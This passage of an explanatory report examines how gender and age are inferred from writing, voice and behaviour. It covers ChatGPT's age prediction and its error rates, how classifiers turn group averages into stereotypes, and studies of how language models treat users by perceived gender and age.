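That test also shows how much the meaning of "older" can vary. Its older English speakers are 50 or over, while its older Chinese speakers come from *SeniorTalk* (2025), a set of conversations among 202 people aged 75 and over from 16 provinces. If a recogniser did worse on the Chinese recordings, the reason could be the language or the speakers' greater age. *SeniorTalk* set its minimum age at 75 partly because two earlier Chinese datasets of "elderly" speech had started at 55.

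*Back to Basics* then selected by hand recordings in which the effects of age on the voice were the dominant feature, to exclude other influences such as dialect. As a result, an 80-year-old with a clear, steady voice may not count as an older speaker. This is similar to the problem with finding women on Twitter through sororities. The test covers people who sound old, so its results may exaggerate how badly speech recognisers do with older people in general.

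### Adult or minor

The coarsest age label has only two values, "adult" and "minor", and technology companies now assign it to very large numbers of people. OpenAI began predicting the ages of ChatGPT users in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system uses how long an account has existed, when the person is usually active, how their use changes over time and their stated age. *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page from November 2026, also lists the general topics a person talks about.

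This is an inferred label that can override a self-reported one. A user who gave an adult's date of birth may still be put in the version for teenagers, and a new prediction can move someone there after months of ordinary use. In August 2026, OpenAI named that version ChatGPT for Teens and added features to it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) states that anyone who gives their age as 13 to 17, or whom the system estimates to be under 18, goes into it automatically. Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that the company expected to complete the worldwide rollout within two weeks.

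The teen version restricts graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual or romantic role play and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. The chatbot is also not supposed to encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. OpenAI justifies these limits with research on child development, which has found that teenagers differ from adults in how they perceive risk, control impulses, respond to their peers and regulate emotions.

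The argument for predicting age rather than just asking is that children can lie, and a 13-year-old who registers as an adult would otherwise get none of these protections. Putting a child in the adult version is also a worse mistake than putting an adult in the teen version, because the child may receive harmful material, while the adult loses some content until they prove their age. OpenAI therefore chooses the teen version when the system is unsure.

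The system still makes both mistakes. In March 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the system had classified about 12% of minors as adults, according to The Decoder and Sherwood News. The Decoder gives a figure of about 100 million users under 18 each week, so 12% would be about 12 million people. OpenAI postponed a planned "adult mode" with erotic content amid such concerns. The 12% figure predates the August launch, and the system may have improved since.

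In October 2026, Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported on test accounts that its staff had registered as adult accounts. None switched to the teen version over many days, even after the testers told the chatbot they were 13 and it acknowledged this. The institute, which gets part of its funding from the AI industry, worries that the product could give parents false confidence. The testers may not have used the accounts when or how real 13-year-olds do, so the result doesn't provide an error rate, but it does show that a child can state their age and still be treated as an adult.

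There is no published rate for the opposite mistake, treating adults as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes paying adult subscribers who were placed in the teen version, and suggests that new accounts, late-night use or questions on teenage topics might be the cause. A system YouTube introduced in 2025 also wrongly restricted large numbers of adults' accounts, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026).

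Even a low error rate for adults could affect many people, because most users are adults. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are minors. If the system misclassifies 12% of the minors as adults, it puts the other 88 in the teen version. If it also misclassifies 5% of the 900 adults as minors, it adds 45 adults, about a third of everyone there.

An adult wrongly classified as a minor can appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks ages. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. It deletes these within seven days and sends OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI then stops predicting that person's age. In January, OpenAI promised that misclassified users would always have a quick way to appeal. By November, it said on its help page that the option was not available on every account, but that users who lost the adult version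 after a new prediction could use it at any time.

Some users object that they have to hand over more personal information to correct the company's mistake. One wrote on Reddit that they would rather delete their account than send a selfie. The selfie may also replace one guess with another, since software estimates the person's age from their face. A 19-year-old who looks 16 and has no identity document could lose the appeal.

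The two-way label has the usual faults of wide age bands. It puts the same restrictions on a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, but treats the 17-year-old differently from a friend who has just turned 18. Such a wide band is easier to defend in a safety rule than in research, because many laws also use 18 as a cutoff and a chatbot company has to choose one.

However, OpenAI's age labels would make poor research data. OpenAI treats users as minors when their age is uncertain, so the "under 18" group contains some adults as well as teenagers. Comparing what the two groups ask about would also be circular, because the system may use people's topics to predict their age.

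## How training on the labels produces stereotypes

Training a program on gender or age labels can lead to stereotyping even when every author is labelled correctly. The program learns which words one group uses more than another, then uses those group differences to guess the gender or age of individual people.

### How a classifier learns from labelled authors

Logistic regression is one of the simplest ways to do this, and Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, give it a chapter. The program has a number, called a weight, for every word. To classify an author, it adds up the weights of the words the author uses and converts the total into a probability:

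z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x₁ is 1 if the author uses the first word and 0 if not, w₁ is that word's weight, and b is a starting value that is the same for everyone. The result, p, is the estimated probability that the author's label is F, and it is 50% when z is 0. Each word the author uses raises p if its weight is positive and lowers p if its weight is negative.

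All the weights start at zero, so the first estimate is 50% for every author. The program compares each estimate with the author's label, counting F as 1 and M as 0, and adjusts the weights:

new weight = old weight + step size × (label − p) × x

If a woman uses hearts, label − p is 0.5 and the weight for hearts goes up slightly. If a man uses them, the weight goes down. The program goes through the authors repeatedly until the increases and decreases cancel out.

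Suppose 60 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men in the training data use hearts, and whether someone uses hearts is the program's only input. Training sets b to −0.69 and the weight for hearts to 1.79. For anyone who uses hearts, z is 1.10 and p is 75%, the share of women among the 80 heart users. For anyone who doesn't, p is 33%.

These probabilities are accurate for the two sets of people, but everyone in a set gets the same one. If the program has to assign each author a label, it assigns F to all heart users and M to everyone else. It labels 140 of the 200 authors correctly, or 70%, but mislabels all 20 men who use hearts and all 40 women who don't. Its labels also exaggerate the difference between women and men. Everyone it labels F uses hearts and nobody it labels M does, whereas in fact 60% of the women and 20% of the men use them.

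A real classifier uses thousands of words, so other evidence, such as a man's mention of his wife, can outweigh the hearts. But the program still classifies a new author only by how closely the text resembles the writing of the labelled women and the labelled men. It treats the author as typical of one group or the other, and labels a man F if his vocabulary is closer to the women's average. Neural networks can take account of how words combine, but if they train on the same labels, they too learn whatever distinguishes the labelled groups.

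The program predicts age the same way, except that it needs a set of weights for each age band. If most people who write about exams are teenagers, mentioning exams will make a 45-year-old seem younger.

### Styles that contradict the averages

Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen (2014), in *Gender Identity and Lexical Variation in Social Media*, trained a classifier of this kind and studied the people it misclassified. They collected 9.2 million tweets that 14,464 American users posted in the first half of 2011, and inferred the users' genders from their first names.

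The classifier used the 10,000 most common words and symbols. With so many, some weights can reflect coincidence. If three men and no women happen to mention "John", the classifier may treat the name as near-certain proof that the writer is a man. The researchers therefore used regularisation, which limits how much any one word can count. For users outside the training data, the classifier matched the name-based label 88.0% of the time. Always answering "male" would have matched it 56% of the time.

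The words that distinguished the groups were mostly expected. Women used more emoticons, emotion words and abbreviations such as "omg", while men used more swear words, numbers and technology terms. Men also mentioned people, teams and products by name about 30% more often. Earlier researchers had summarised such differences by calling women's language "involved" and men's "informational". Bamman and colleagues found this unconvincing because many of the names were of athletes and teams, which fans mention to engage with one another. Swearing, which men did more often, is also expressive.

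The researchers then took equal numbers of men and women and grouped them by vocabulary, without using the gender labels. Their program put users into 20 clusters at random, calculated the average word use in each cluster, and moved each user to the cluster whose average was closest to their own word use. It then repeated the last two steps. Of the 17 clusters with at least 100 users, 14 were at least 60% female or 60% male, so vocabulary and gender were clearly related. But word use in several clusters contradicted the overall averages for their majority gender. The table gives some rates per 100 words.

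| Users | Share of women | Dictionary words | Non-standard words such as "luv" | Taboo words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 100% | 74.2 | 3.6 | 0.47 |
| All men | 0% | 74.9 | 3.4 | 0.69 |
| Cluster on husbands, recipes and blogging | 90% | 75.6 | 1.9 | 0.14 |
| Cluster on software | 15% | 77.7 | 1.3 | 0.34 |
| Cluster on sport | 11% | 75.9 | 1.7 | 0.36 |
| Cluster with features of African-American English | 26% | 69.0 | 11.2 | 2.32 |

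On average, women used slightly fewer dictionary words than men and more non-standard ones. The cluster of users who wrote about husbands and recipes used more dictionary words and fewer non-standard ones, although nine in ten were women. The mostly male software and sport clusters used fewer taboo words than the average woman. The cluster with features of African-American English was also mostly male, but its members used non-standard words at three times the average rate for women. Someone who knew only the averages for men and women would have the wrong expectations of all four clusters.

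There were also 1,242 men in mostly female clusters and 1,052 women in mostly male ones. Bamman and colleagues wanted to know whether these users, whom a developer might regard as noise, had anything in common, so they looked at whom each user talked to. They counted two users as friends if each had addressed the other in tweets at least two weeks apart.

| Users | Average share of friends of the same gender |
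|---|---|
| All women | 58% |
| The tenth of women whose language the classifier rated most female | 77% |
| The tenth of women whose language it rated least female | 40% |
| All men | 67% |
| The tenth of men whose language it rated most male | 78% |
| The tenth of men whose language it rated least male | 49% |

Users the classifier mislabelled had significantly fewer friends of their own gender. The 16-year-old boy in the Dutch guessing game fits this pattern, since he talked mostly with girls and most players thought he was a girl.

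Bamman and colleagues explain the pattern by suggesting that people adapt their language to their audience. But the figures would look much the same if people instead chose friends who already shared their interests and vocabulary. Some of the classifier's apparent errors may also be errors in the name-based labels. These probably explain little of the pattern, because few users in the sample had ambiguous names. For half the users, at least 99.6% of people with their first name were of one gender.

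Either explanation weakens the case for essentialism, because if women's vocabulary came from a fixed nature, it should not vary so much with their social circle.

### Two labels in, two groups out

Bamman and colleagues warn that an analysis starting with two genders becomes a "house of mirrors", in which researchers can find only evidence for the division they assumed. A researcher supplies two labels, and training produces the weights that best separate them. The researcher then presents the words with the largest weights as a description of how women and men write. This procedure can't reveal that the women in the data write in several quite different ways, or that some users are neither women nor men.

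An accuracy of 88% shows that a model can predict the two labels from the text, but it doesn't validate dividing the users this way. Other pairs, such as "sports fan" and "not a sports fan" or "parent" and "not a parent", might also be predictable. A researcher who never tries them won't find out whether they describe the users better.

The warning is slightly too strong, because a two-way analysis can find no difference. If women and men used words in the same way, the classifier would do no better than chance, showing that the labels had no connection with vocabulary. Clustering also depends on the researchers' choices. Bamman and colleagues set the number of clusters at 20 and assigned each user to only one, although a software developer may also tweet about recipes. But they could still compare the clusters with the gender labels afterwards and discover styles that a list of "male" and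 "female" words would not have shown.

### When genre looks like gender

A word can distinguish women from men in a dataset even if gender has no effect on who uses it. Herring and Paolillo (2006), in *Gender and genre variation in weblogs*, investigated this possibility after the Gender Genie website became popular with bloggers. The site guessed an author's gender by counting common words. Earlier research had linked some of these words to women, including pronouns such as "I" and "she", and others to men, including "the", "a" and numbers.

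Herring had already found that women wrote more of the personal diaries, while men wrote almost all "filter" blogs, which link to news and other outside material and comment on it. To separate gender from genre, Herring and Paolillo collected 127 diary and filter entries from 44 blogs, with 31 to 33 entries for each combination of gender and entry type.

With genre balanced in this way, women and men did not differ overall in their use of either the "female" or the "male" words. Diary entries had more "female" words and filter entries had more "male" words, whether a woman or a man wrote them. In one man's entry about his lack of sleep, about 9% of the words were "female" and 6% were "male". In a woman's entry about the Iraq war, the figures were 3% and 10%.

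Of the 12 features that Herring and Paolillo tested, five still differed by gender. Counting related forms such as "us" and "his", women used "we", "he" and quantifiers such as "some" more often, and men used "you" and numbers more often. The differences for "you" and quantifiers were the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. When they pasted 66 of the entries into the Gender Genie, it got the author's gender right 45.5% of the time. Its answers matched the entry's genre (diary or filter) more often, 61% of the time.

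The sample was small enough that the study could have missed modest differences, and the labels recorded perceived gender. The researchers also looked only at common words, and expected that women and men might still differ in, for example, how politely or assertively they wrote. The study shows that genre can account for a difference previously attributed to gender, but these limits mean it doesn't prove that men and women blog identically.

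Suppose women and men write equal numbers of blogs. Each blog is either a diary or a link blog, and the number of pronouns in it depends only on its type.

| Type of blog | Share of women's blogs | Share of men's blogs | Pronouns per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diary | 70% | 30% | 12 |
| Link blog | 30% | 70% | 6 |

Women average 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 6 = 10.2 pronouns per 100 words, and men average 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.8. Women therefore use about 31% more pronouns overall, even though pronouns are equally frequent in women's and men's diaries.

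A classifier trained on these blogs would put the boundary between 6 and 12 pronouns. With 100 women and 100 men, it would label 70 of each correctly, an accuracy of 70%. It would label all 30 men who keep diaries as women, and all 30 women who run link blogs as men. More training data couldn't correct this, because the pronouns give no information about gender beyond what the type of blog gives. On a website that hosts only diaries, the classifier would label everyone as a woman.

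Recording the genre helps researchers describe how people write, because they can compare diaries with diaries and link blogs with link blogs and see that women and men don't differ within a genre. But a program trained to predict gender can still use the genre as evidence, because 70% of diarists are women. To prevent this, developers would have to train it on equal numbers of women and men in each genre, which in this example would leave it no gender differences to learn.

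Ideas about gender may be the reason that more women keep diaries, so one could object that genre should not count as a separate factor. In that case, gender affects the average number of pronouns only by influencing which kind of blog people write. A researcher who concluded that women use more pronouns because they are more interested in people would still be wrong about the cause.

The same mistake is possible with speech. Koolen and van Cranenburgh (2017), in *These are not the Stereotypes You are Looking For*, mention research that found gender differences in the conversations of the British National Corpus, a large collection of English. But women were more often recorded at home and men at work, and people talk differently in those two settings whatever their gender.

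### Bestsellers and prize nominees

Koolen and van Cranenburgh studied Dutch-language novels. Their first set contained 401 books from 2007 to 2012 that were popular in bookshops or libraries, with almost equal numbers by women and men. A program counted how often each novel used words from 66 categories, such as emotions, work and the body. Novels by women and men differed significantly in 48 categories, and most of the largest differences matched stereotypes. Pronouns made up 12.6% of the words in women's novels and 10.1% in men's. Women used more words for emotions and the home, while men used more numbers and words about work. The pattern remained within thrillers and within general fiction.

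Few of the literary novels by women were originally Dutch, so a comparison by gender was partly a comparison between translations and originals. A researcher could easily have missed this, since the set was balanced by gender and contained only novels. "Thriller" was also too broad a category, because the Dutch "literary thriller" has a distinctive style and subject matter, and publishers associate it with female authors.

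The second, more uniform set contained 50 novels originally written in Dutch and nominated for the two best-known Dutch literary prizes. Koolen and van Cranenburgh also trained a classifier on the first set and tested it on both, using different novels for training and testing.

| Result | Popular novels | Prize nominees |
|---|---|---|
| Word categories with a significant gender difference | 48 of 66 | 0 of 66 |
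| Classifier's F1 score | 82.9 | 70.6 |
| Women's novels classified as men's | 26 of 196 (13%) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Men's novels classified as women's | 40 of 191 (21%) | 2 of 26 (8%) |

The result in the first row is less dramatic than it looks. With only 50 novels, a difference has to be large to reach statistical significance, as Koolen and van Cranenburgh acknowledge. Among the nominees, the gaps in words about work and anger almost disappeared, but many others shrank only slightly, and five widened, including those for positive emotions and negations such as "not".

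The classifier correctly labelled 87% of the women in the first set but only half of the nominated women. It had probably learned, in part, what popular fiction by women looks like, and so mislabelled literary novels by women as men's. Someone who trusted its labels could conclude that literary writing is masculine.

Averages can also hide variation within a gender. Among the nominees, women and men used words about the body equally often on average, but the men varied more. Some men used these words less than the women did, and a similar number used them more. Koolen and van Cranenburgh therefore recommend plotting every novel's score, which shows how far the groups overlap and whether a few authors are responsible for a difference.

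They want researchers to keep using gender labels. Women wrote only 26.2% of the novels nominated for the two prizes, and researchers can't investigate why without knowing the authors' gender. They advise researchers to match the texts more closely and to be as sceptical of results that confirm a stereotype as of results that contradict one.

### The case for using average differences

Defenders of gender and age prediction can reply that the average differences are real and that a program can use them whatever their cause. The 88% accuracy on Twitter users would have been impossible without these differences.

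There is also evidence that topic doesn't explain everything. For *Gender Attribution*, Sarawgi, Gajulapalli and Choi (2011) collected blog posts on seven topics, with 20 by women and 20 by men on each. They matched the posts closely. For a woman's post about a particular television series, for example, they looked for a man's post about the same series. Their best method, which used short sequences of letters, identified the author's gender 71.3% of the time, and 68.3% of the time on a topic that was missing from the training data. Something other than the broad topic therefore distinguished the women's posts from the men's, possibly whether a post was a diary or a commentary, which the researchers did not balance.

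Sarawgi and colleagues also trained their programs on the blogs and tested them on scientific papers. The best result was 61.5%, which they interpret as a sign that gendered style persists even in formal writing. This is much weaker evidence, because only two of the eight methods scored above 53% and the papers came from just ten researchers, whose personal habits could have affected the result.

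*What Can Go Wrong in Authorship Profiling* (Chen, Roth and Falenska, 2024) lists uses that others have proposed for such programs, including forensics, marketing, detecting abuse and adding demographic information to social research. All these uses require a program to work on texts unlike those it was trained on. Chen and colleagues tested this with the blogs from 2004 and the social media conversations from the 2013 PAN contest, two datasets in which people had stated their own gender and age. The table shows the accuracy of RoBERTa, a neural language model from 2019 that did best overall when the training and test texts came from the same dataset.

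| Training data | Test data | Gender | Age band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | Blogs | 79% | 76% |
| Conversations | Blogs | 69% | 38% |
| Conversations | Conversations | 64% | 65% |
| Blogs | Conversations | 55% | 37% |

Random guessing would get gender right 50% of the time and age, which had three bands, 33% of the time. Some of what the model learned about gender from the conversations also applied to blogs, but almost nothing it learned about age did. Misclassifications were also common on topics that one group wrote about much more than the other, as expected if the model relied on stereotyped subjects. *Unfair Mistakes on Social Media* (2025) cites this work for the general point that profiling programs overfit, meaning they learn peculiarities of their training data that don't apply elsewhere.

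That study concerns a related forensic task, identifying the person who wrote a text. According to Lee's summary, the study found that when the real author was not among the candidates, the program tended to choose someone from the author's demographic group. Such a program could lead police to suspect an innocent person partly because they share the culprit's gender or age.

As with names, estimates for a whole group are safer than individual labels, and researchers can correct them for known error rates. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 88% of women and 88% of men, and it labels 60% of a website's users F. The true share of women is (0.60 − 0.12) / (0.88 − 0.12), or about 63%.

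This correction works only if the error rates are the same on the new data, and for the Dutch novels they weren't. The classifier attributed 14 of the 50 nominated novels to women, but women wrote 24 of them. A researcher who corrected that count using the error rates from the popular novels would get about five.

Researchers can use average differences to make cautious estimates about groups if they check the error rates on the same kind of text. These differences don't justify labelling an individual author by gender or age, since even 88% accuracy means mislabelling about one author in eight. They also don't show why the groups differ, or that the difference will be the same in another genre or decade.

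Developers interested in style could label the text instead of the author. In *Feels Feminine to Me* (Chen, Falk and colleagues, 2025), 130 people rated the style of 510 texts on a five-point scale from "very feminine" to "very masculine", with ten ratings for each text. The researchers argue that inferring authors' identities from their language reinforces stereotypes and marginalises people who don't write as others expect. A style rating describes only the text, so it isn't an error if readers find a man's writing feminine.

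However, agreement among the raters was low, at 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose only to 0.31 for the ratings they were most confident about. The instructions also included examples of masculine and feminine style, which may have suggested some of the answers. As with guesses about an author's gender, dataset creators should keep all ten ratings for each text, not just the most common one.

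## How language models treat users by perceived gender and age

A general-purpose language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can answer users differently depending on their apparent gender or age, even though it has no column to fill in for either. Users may state their gender or age ("I'm a 70-year-old woman"), or their wording or interests may suggest it, much as hearts suggested a girl to players of the Dutch guessing game. If they speak to a model that processes sound directly rather than a transcript, their voice may also suggest it.

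Users can't look up and correct a chatbot's guess about their gender or age as they could an inferred label in a dataset. Researchers have to work out from the model's answers or internal calculations whether it has made a guess.

### Adaptation and stereotyping

Giving users different answers is sometimes appropriate. If a nine-year-old tells a chatbot her age and asks for an explanation of gravity that she can understand, a short answer without equations is a useful adaptation. But if a 75-year-old man asks aloud how gravity works, without mentioning his age, and the chatbot gives him the same childish answer because he sounds old, it is stereotyping him. He didn't ask for a simpler answer, and his age is no evidence that he needs one.

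Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Personalization Without Stereotyping* that a speech model should use a speaker's gender or age only if the user asks it to. They test adaptation to age only with children and adults, because deciding how to adapt to older speakers would require assumptions about what older people can do.

This rule is easy to test, but it is sometimes too strict. If a small child asks a chatbot about a dangerous stunt, most parents would want it to consider the child's age without being asked. The rule can also be too lenient, because a model can answer a request for a personal answer with a stereotype. For example, a 70-year-old woman might ask for holiday ideas that suit her and get a list of knitting retreats. So it also matters whether the adaptation fits the person, or at least matches what people in their group say they want.

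### Gender and age stated in the prompt

Advertisers and campaigners may ask a model to write for a particular audience. In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) had GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2.1 write short messages about energy aimed at women or men in four age groups. The main test produced 440 messages from each model and also varied the US region, the theme and whether the message supported fossil fuels or clean energy.

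One of Islam's measures compares words that express certainty, such as "will" and "must", with hedges, such as "might" and "could". For each message, the score is

(certain words − hedges) / (certain words + hedges)

so it runs from −1 for a message with only hedges to 1 for a message with only certain words.

| Model | Average score, messages for women | Average score, messages for men |
|---|---|---|
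| GPT-4o | −0.19 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.3 | −0.32 | −0.18 |
| Mistral Large 2.1 | −0.26 | −0.14 |

All three models hedged more when they wrote for women. GPT-4o used more verbs that put the reader in control when it wrote for men, but the other two models showed no significant difference. Mistral gave women more direct commands. The words "trailblazer" and "innovator" were typical of GPT-4o's messages for men, and "comfort", "home" and "tradition" were typical of its messages for women. In a smaller test without regions or themes, all three models used far more warm words, such as "caring", for people aged 65 and over, although each model wrote only four messages for that group.

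The models were following an instruction to tailor the text, so some difference was to be expected, but the way they tailored it resembles familiar stereotypes. Islam did not measure whether the messages persuaded anyone or compare them with what women and men prefer, so the results don't show that women would find the hedged messages less convincing.

Models also supply an age when the prompt doesn't specify one. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (Sojib, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) examined 594 stories by Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B on 22 everyday topics, such as online banking and making friends. The prompts were split equally between stories "for a person", "for a younger adult" and "for an older adult". Another language model coded each main character's age, mostly from clues such as career stage, because few stories stated it.

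| Prompt | Median age of the main character |
|---|---|
| "a younger adult" | 23 |
| "a person" | 30 |
| "an older adult" | 72 |

Only 6% of the characters in the "person" stories were aged 40 to 59. The older characters were mostly 70 or over, so the whole collection had almost no middle-aged characters. Gemini named 64 of its 66 older characters Arthur.

In about 55% of the stories about older adults, someone younger helped the main character, while friends of the same age helped in 8%. Older characters used technology to cope with difficulties, and younger ones used it to try new things. Some of the help was overbearing, such as a refrigerator that locks away food to protect its owner. Even the cheerful stories could be patronising, such as one that introduces Margaret as keen to change careers "despite her age".

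Older characters solved the main problem themselves in 46% of stories, compared with 57% for younger ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. These results do not show that the models portrayed older people as helpless. Sojib and colleagues also had no human-written stories for comparison, so the models may be no worse than human authors. The prompt was also ambiguous, because a story "for an older adult" could mean one intended for an older reader.

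### Wording

The way people phrase a request may also reveal something about them. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in two styles. One style used features that linguists have found more often in women's language: hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), words such as "we" and "together", and adjectives such as "lovely". The other was direct and used "I". For example, one prompt began "Compose an email" in the direct style and "Let's compose an email together" in the other.

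When prompts were written in the style associated with women, the four models tested generally replied in plainer language, with shorter words and text that was easier to read. GPT-4's answers were also less formal. The formality of a prompt explained under 4% of the variation in the formality of GPT-4's emails, so the models weren't simply copying the prompts.

In a further test, the researchers told GPT-4 to sign the document with either a woman's or a man's name, and the choice made no difference. Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may treat the style as a proxy for gender, but this result suggests, more simply, that the models respond to the style itself, so a man who hedges would presumably get the same plain email as a woman who does. If GPT-4 simplified its answers because it took the writer for a woman, a woman's name should have had some effect too.

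Whatever the mechanism, women could still get plainer documents on average if they hedge more than men, though a plainer email may be a better one. The difference is probably smaller in everyday use than in the experiment, because the rewritten prompts combined features that are each uncommon. In the collection the requests came from, hedges appeared in about 5% of prompts and tag questions in under 1%.

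### Interests and the model's internal picture of a user

Researchers use probes to look for a language model's internal representation of its user. The model processes text by converting it into long lists of numbers. A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that learns to predict a label from these numbers.

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) used probes on Llama-2-Chat to read a user's age, gender and other traits. The researchers also used a second set of weights, v, to change how the model responded:

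new x = x + N × v

Here x is the model's list of numbers. If v stands for "older adult", a larger N pushes the model further towards answering as if the user were an older adult.

The probes, which used a language model's internal numbers, were 98% accurate for age and 94% for gender. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained an ordinary classifier on only the words and letter sequences in the conversations, and it reached 98% for age and 92% for gender. A language model had played the users in these conversations, and their wording revealed their age and gender. The probes may have detected only this wording, so their accuracy can't establish that the model represents its user's age or gender, though the comparison doesn't rule that out.

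*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) used a better-controlled design. Simulated users followed a script in which they greeted the model, sometimes stating a trait such as gender or age, and then asked for advice over six rounds about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The researchers trained the probes only on the greetings, so the probes could not learn from the training data to associate, say, an interest in clothing design with being a woman. They wrote 14,000 conversations and tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

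Some users stated nothing about themselves but had interests that fitted a stereotype, such as beer for men or going to the mall for teenagers. For these users, the probes' predictions shifted towards the stereotyped group, especially in Llama and Gemma. The models hardly ever named that group when asked directly, for example "What is my gender?", so users could rarely have found out what the chatbot had inferred by asking it.

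Stating a gender reduced the effect but did not remove it. When users had interests stereotypically associated with a gender other than the one they stated, such as a man who designs clothes, Llama's probes indicated the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. In requests for advice or creative writing where the user's gender was relevant, the share of Gemma's answers that mentioned the stereotyped gender also rose by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points. For users who said they were non-binary, Gemma's probes indicated the gender stereotypically associated with their interests in at least 56% of conversations and "non-binary" in at most 39%.

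Neplenbroek and colleagues' attempt to correct the models makes it more likely that the probes detect a belief about the user, and not only that clothing design is a feminine topic. When they added a probe's weights for the stated group to the model's internal numbers, the answers mentioned that group more often, so these numbers affect how the model treats the user. The method failed for users who had not stated their group. Pushing the models towards "no information" made some answers mention the stereotyped group even more often. The models were also small and are now old, and real conversations contain many more clues than scripted ones.

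### Voice

Users can leave their gender and age out of a typed message much more easily than they can disguise their voice. In *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that process sound directly, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o Audio. They used 1,370 recordings of everyday speech, some real and some synthetic, and paired each recording of a woman with one of a man of similar age and accent saying the same words. The models had to choose which of two terms better described the speaker, such as "lawyer" or "legal assistant", or "logical" or "emotional".

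The researchers measured stereotyping with a log odds ratio:

LOR = ln((a × b) / (c × d))

Here a is how often the model chose the masculine term for men, b the feminine term for women, c the masculine term for women, and d the feminine term for men. A score of 0 means the speaker's gender made no difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest scores, 0.63 for jobs and 0.34 for adjectives. A model would score about 0.63 if, for example, it chose the feminine job for 50% of the men and 65% of the women. Llama-Omni, Voxtral and MERaLiON-2 showed no significant bias.

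When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote profiles of men and women from audio of them speaking the same words, it used "authoritative" and "analytical" far more often for the men, and "engaging" and "collaborative" far more often for the women.

Models that were better at recognising a speaker's gender also stereotyped more. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised it 99% of the time, while Voxtral and Llama-Omni did no better than chance. Holtermann and colleagues conclude that the ability to detect gender drives the discrimination. A model must detect a difference before it can act on it, but this comparison covers only seven models, excluding GPT-4o Audio because it declined to guess. The more accurate models were also generally larger and more capable in other ways.

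The researchers' evidence about pitch is stronger because they changed it experimentally. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the feminine job for 50% of the lowest-pitched recordings and 68% of the highest-pitched. In the test with adjectives, the researchers electronically lowered the highest voices to the pitch of the lowest, and the difference disappeared in every model they tested. Models may therefore apply feminine stereotypes to a man with a high voice and masculine stereotypes to a woman with a low one.

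Ambilduke and colleagues also tested eight speech models, but reached a different conclusion about the voice. Each model chose between two continuations of what a speaker had said, one that fit a stereotype and one that went against it, so 50% would be an even balance. The researchers ran the test with the voice alone and again with the speaker's age or gender written in the prompt. The table gives results for elderly speakers, all men with synthetic voices.

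| Model | Elderly speakers recognised | Stereotyped choices, voice alone | Stereotyped choices, age also stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOSS-Audio | 96% | 60% | 79% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 88% | 53% | 85% |
| Voxtral | 13% | 49% | 76% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0% | 44% | 54% |

Voxtral looked fair when it was given only the voice, but this may be because it seldom recognised that the speaker was elderly. Qwen3-Omni usually did recognise this, and its choices were still balanced until the prompt stated the speaker's age. On average, stating the speaker's age raised stereotyped choices by 20 points for elderly speakers. Stating gender raised them by less than 5 points for both women and men.

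The models also adapted poorly to users when doing so would have been useful. When users asked for a recommendation that suited them, the models had to choose between products, such as razors, that differed only in being labelled for men or for women. They chose correctly for 66% of women and 51% of men, although most models could identify a speaker's gender when asked. When the user's gender was written in the prompt, they nearly always chose correctly. In the test with children and adults, speech made the models more likely to give answers meant for children, whoever was speaking, so many adults received them too.

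Holtermann and colleagues found that voices increased stereotyping compared with text, while Ambilduke and colleagues found that most of the stereotyping came from the underlying text model. The findings differ partly because Holtermann and colleagues compared the voice with a transcript that had a typical male or female name attached, and a name is a weaker clue than a direct statement such as "the speaker is female". They also asked the models to describe the speaker, which invites them to use the voice, whereas asking for a continuation does not. And the two teams tested almost entirely different models. A developer can't assume from either study that a new speech model will ignore a speaker's voice, or that it will stereotype the speaker because of it.

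Users may care whether a model treats them differently based on perceived gender or age, even if the effects are small. In Holtermann and colleagues' survey of 1,000 Americans, 43.6% said they would avoid a voice system that inferred traits such as gender to shape its answers.

### Younger women and older men

Most of these experiments examined gender and age separately. Each of Islam's messages had a target gender and a target age, but the analysis did not look at how the two interact. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) provides the main evidence that they interact.

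American census data show no clear difference in age between working women and working men. Yet in nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sites including Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, women were consistently younger than men. Some of the gap reflects who becomes famous. Female celebrities on the film website IMDb were 6.5 years younger than male ones on average, going by their dates of birth, so the age gap in their pictures was real. Google's images of ordinary occupations are better evidence of distortion. In its images of sales workers, the women were younger than the men, although women who work in sales are older than their male colleagues.

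The researchers then had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, half for women's names and half for men's. They chose names that people associate with similar ages. The table shows how the résumés for women differed from those for men in the same occupation.

| Feature of the résumé | Difference for women's names |
|---|---|
| Age | 1.6 years younger |
| Graduation | 1.3 years more recent |
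| Relevant experience | 0.9 years less |

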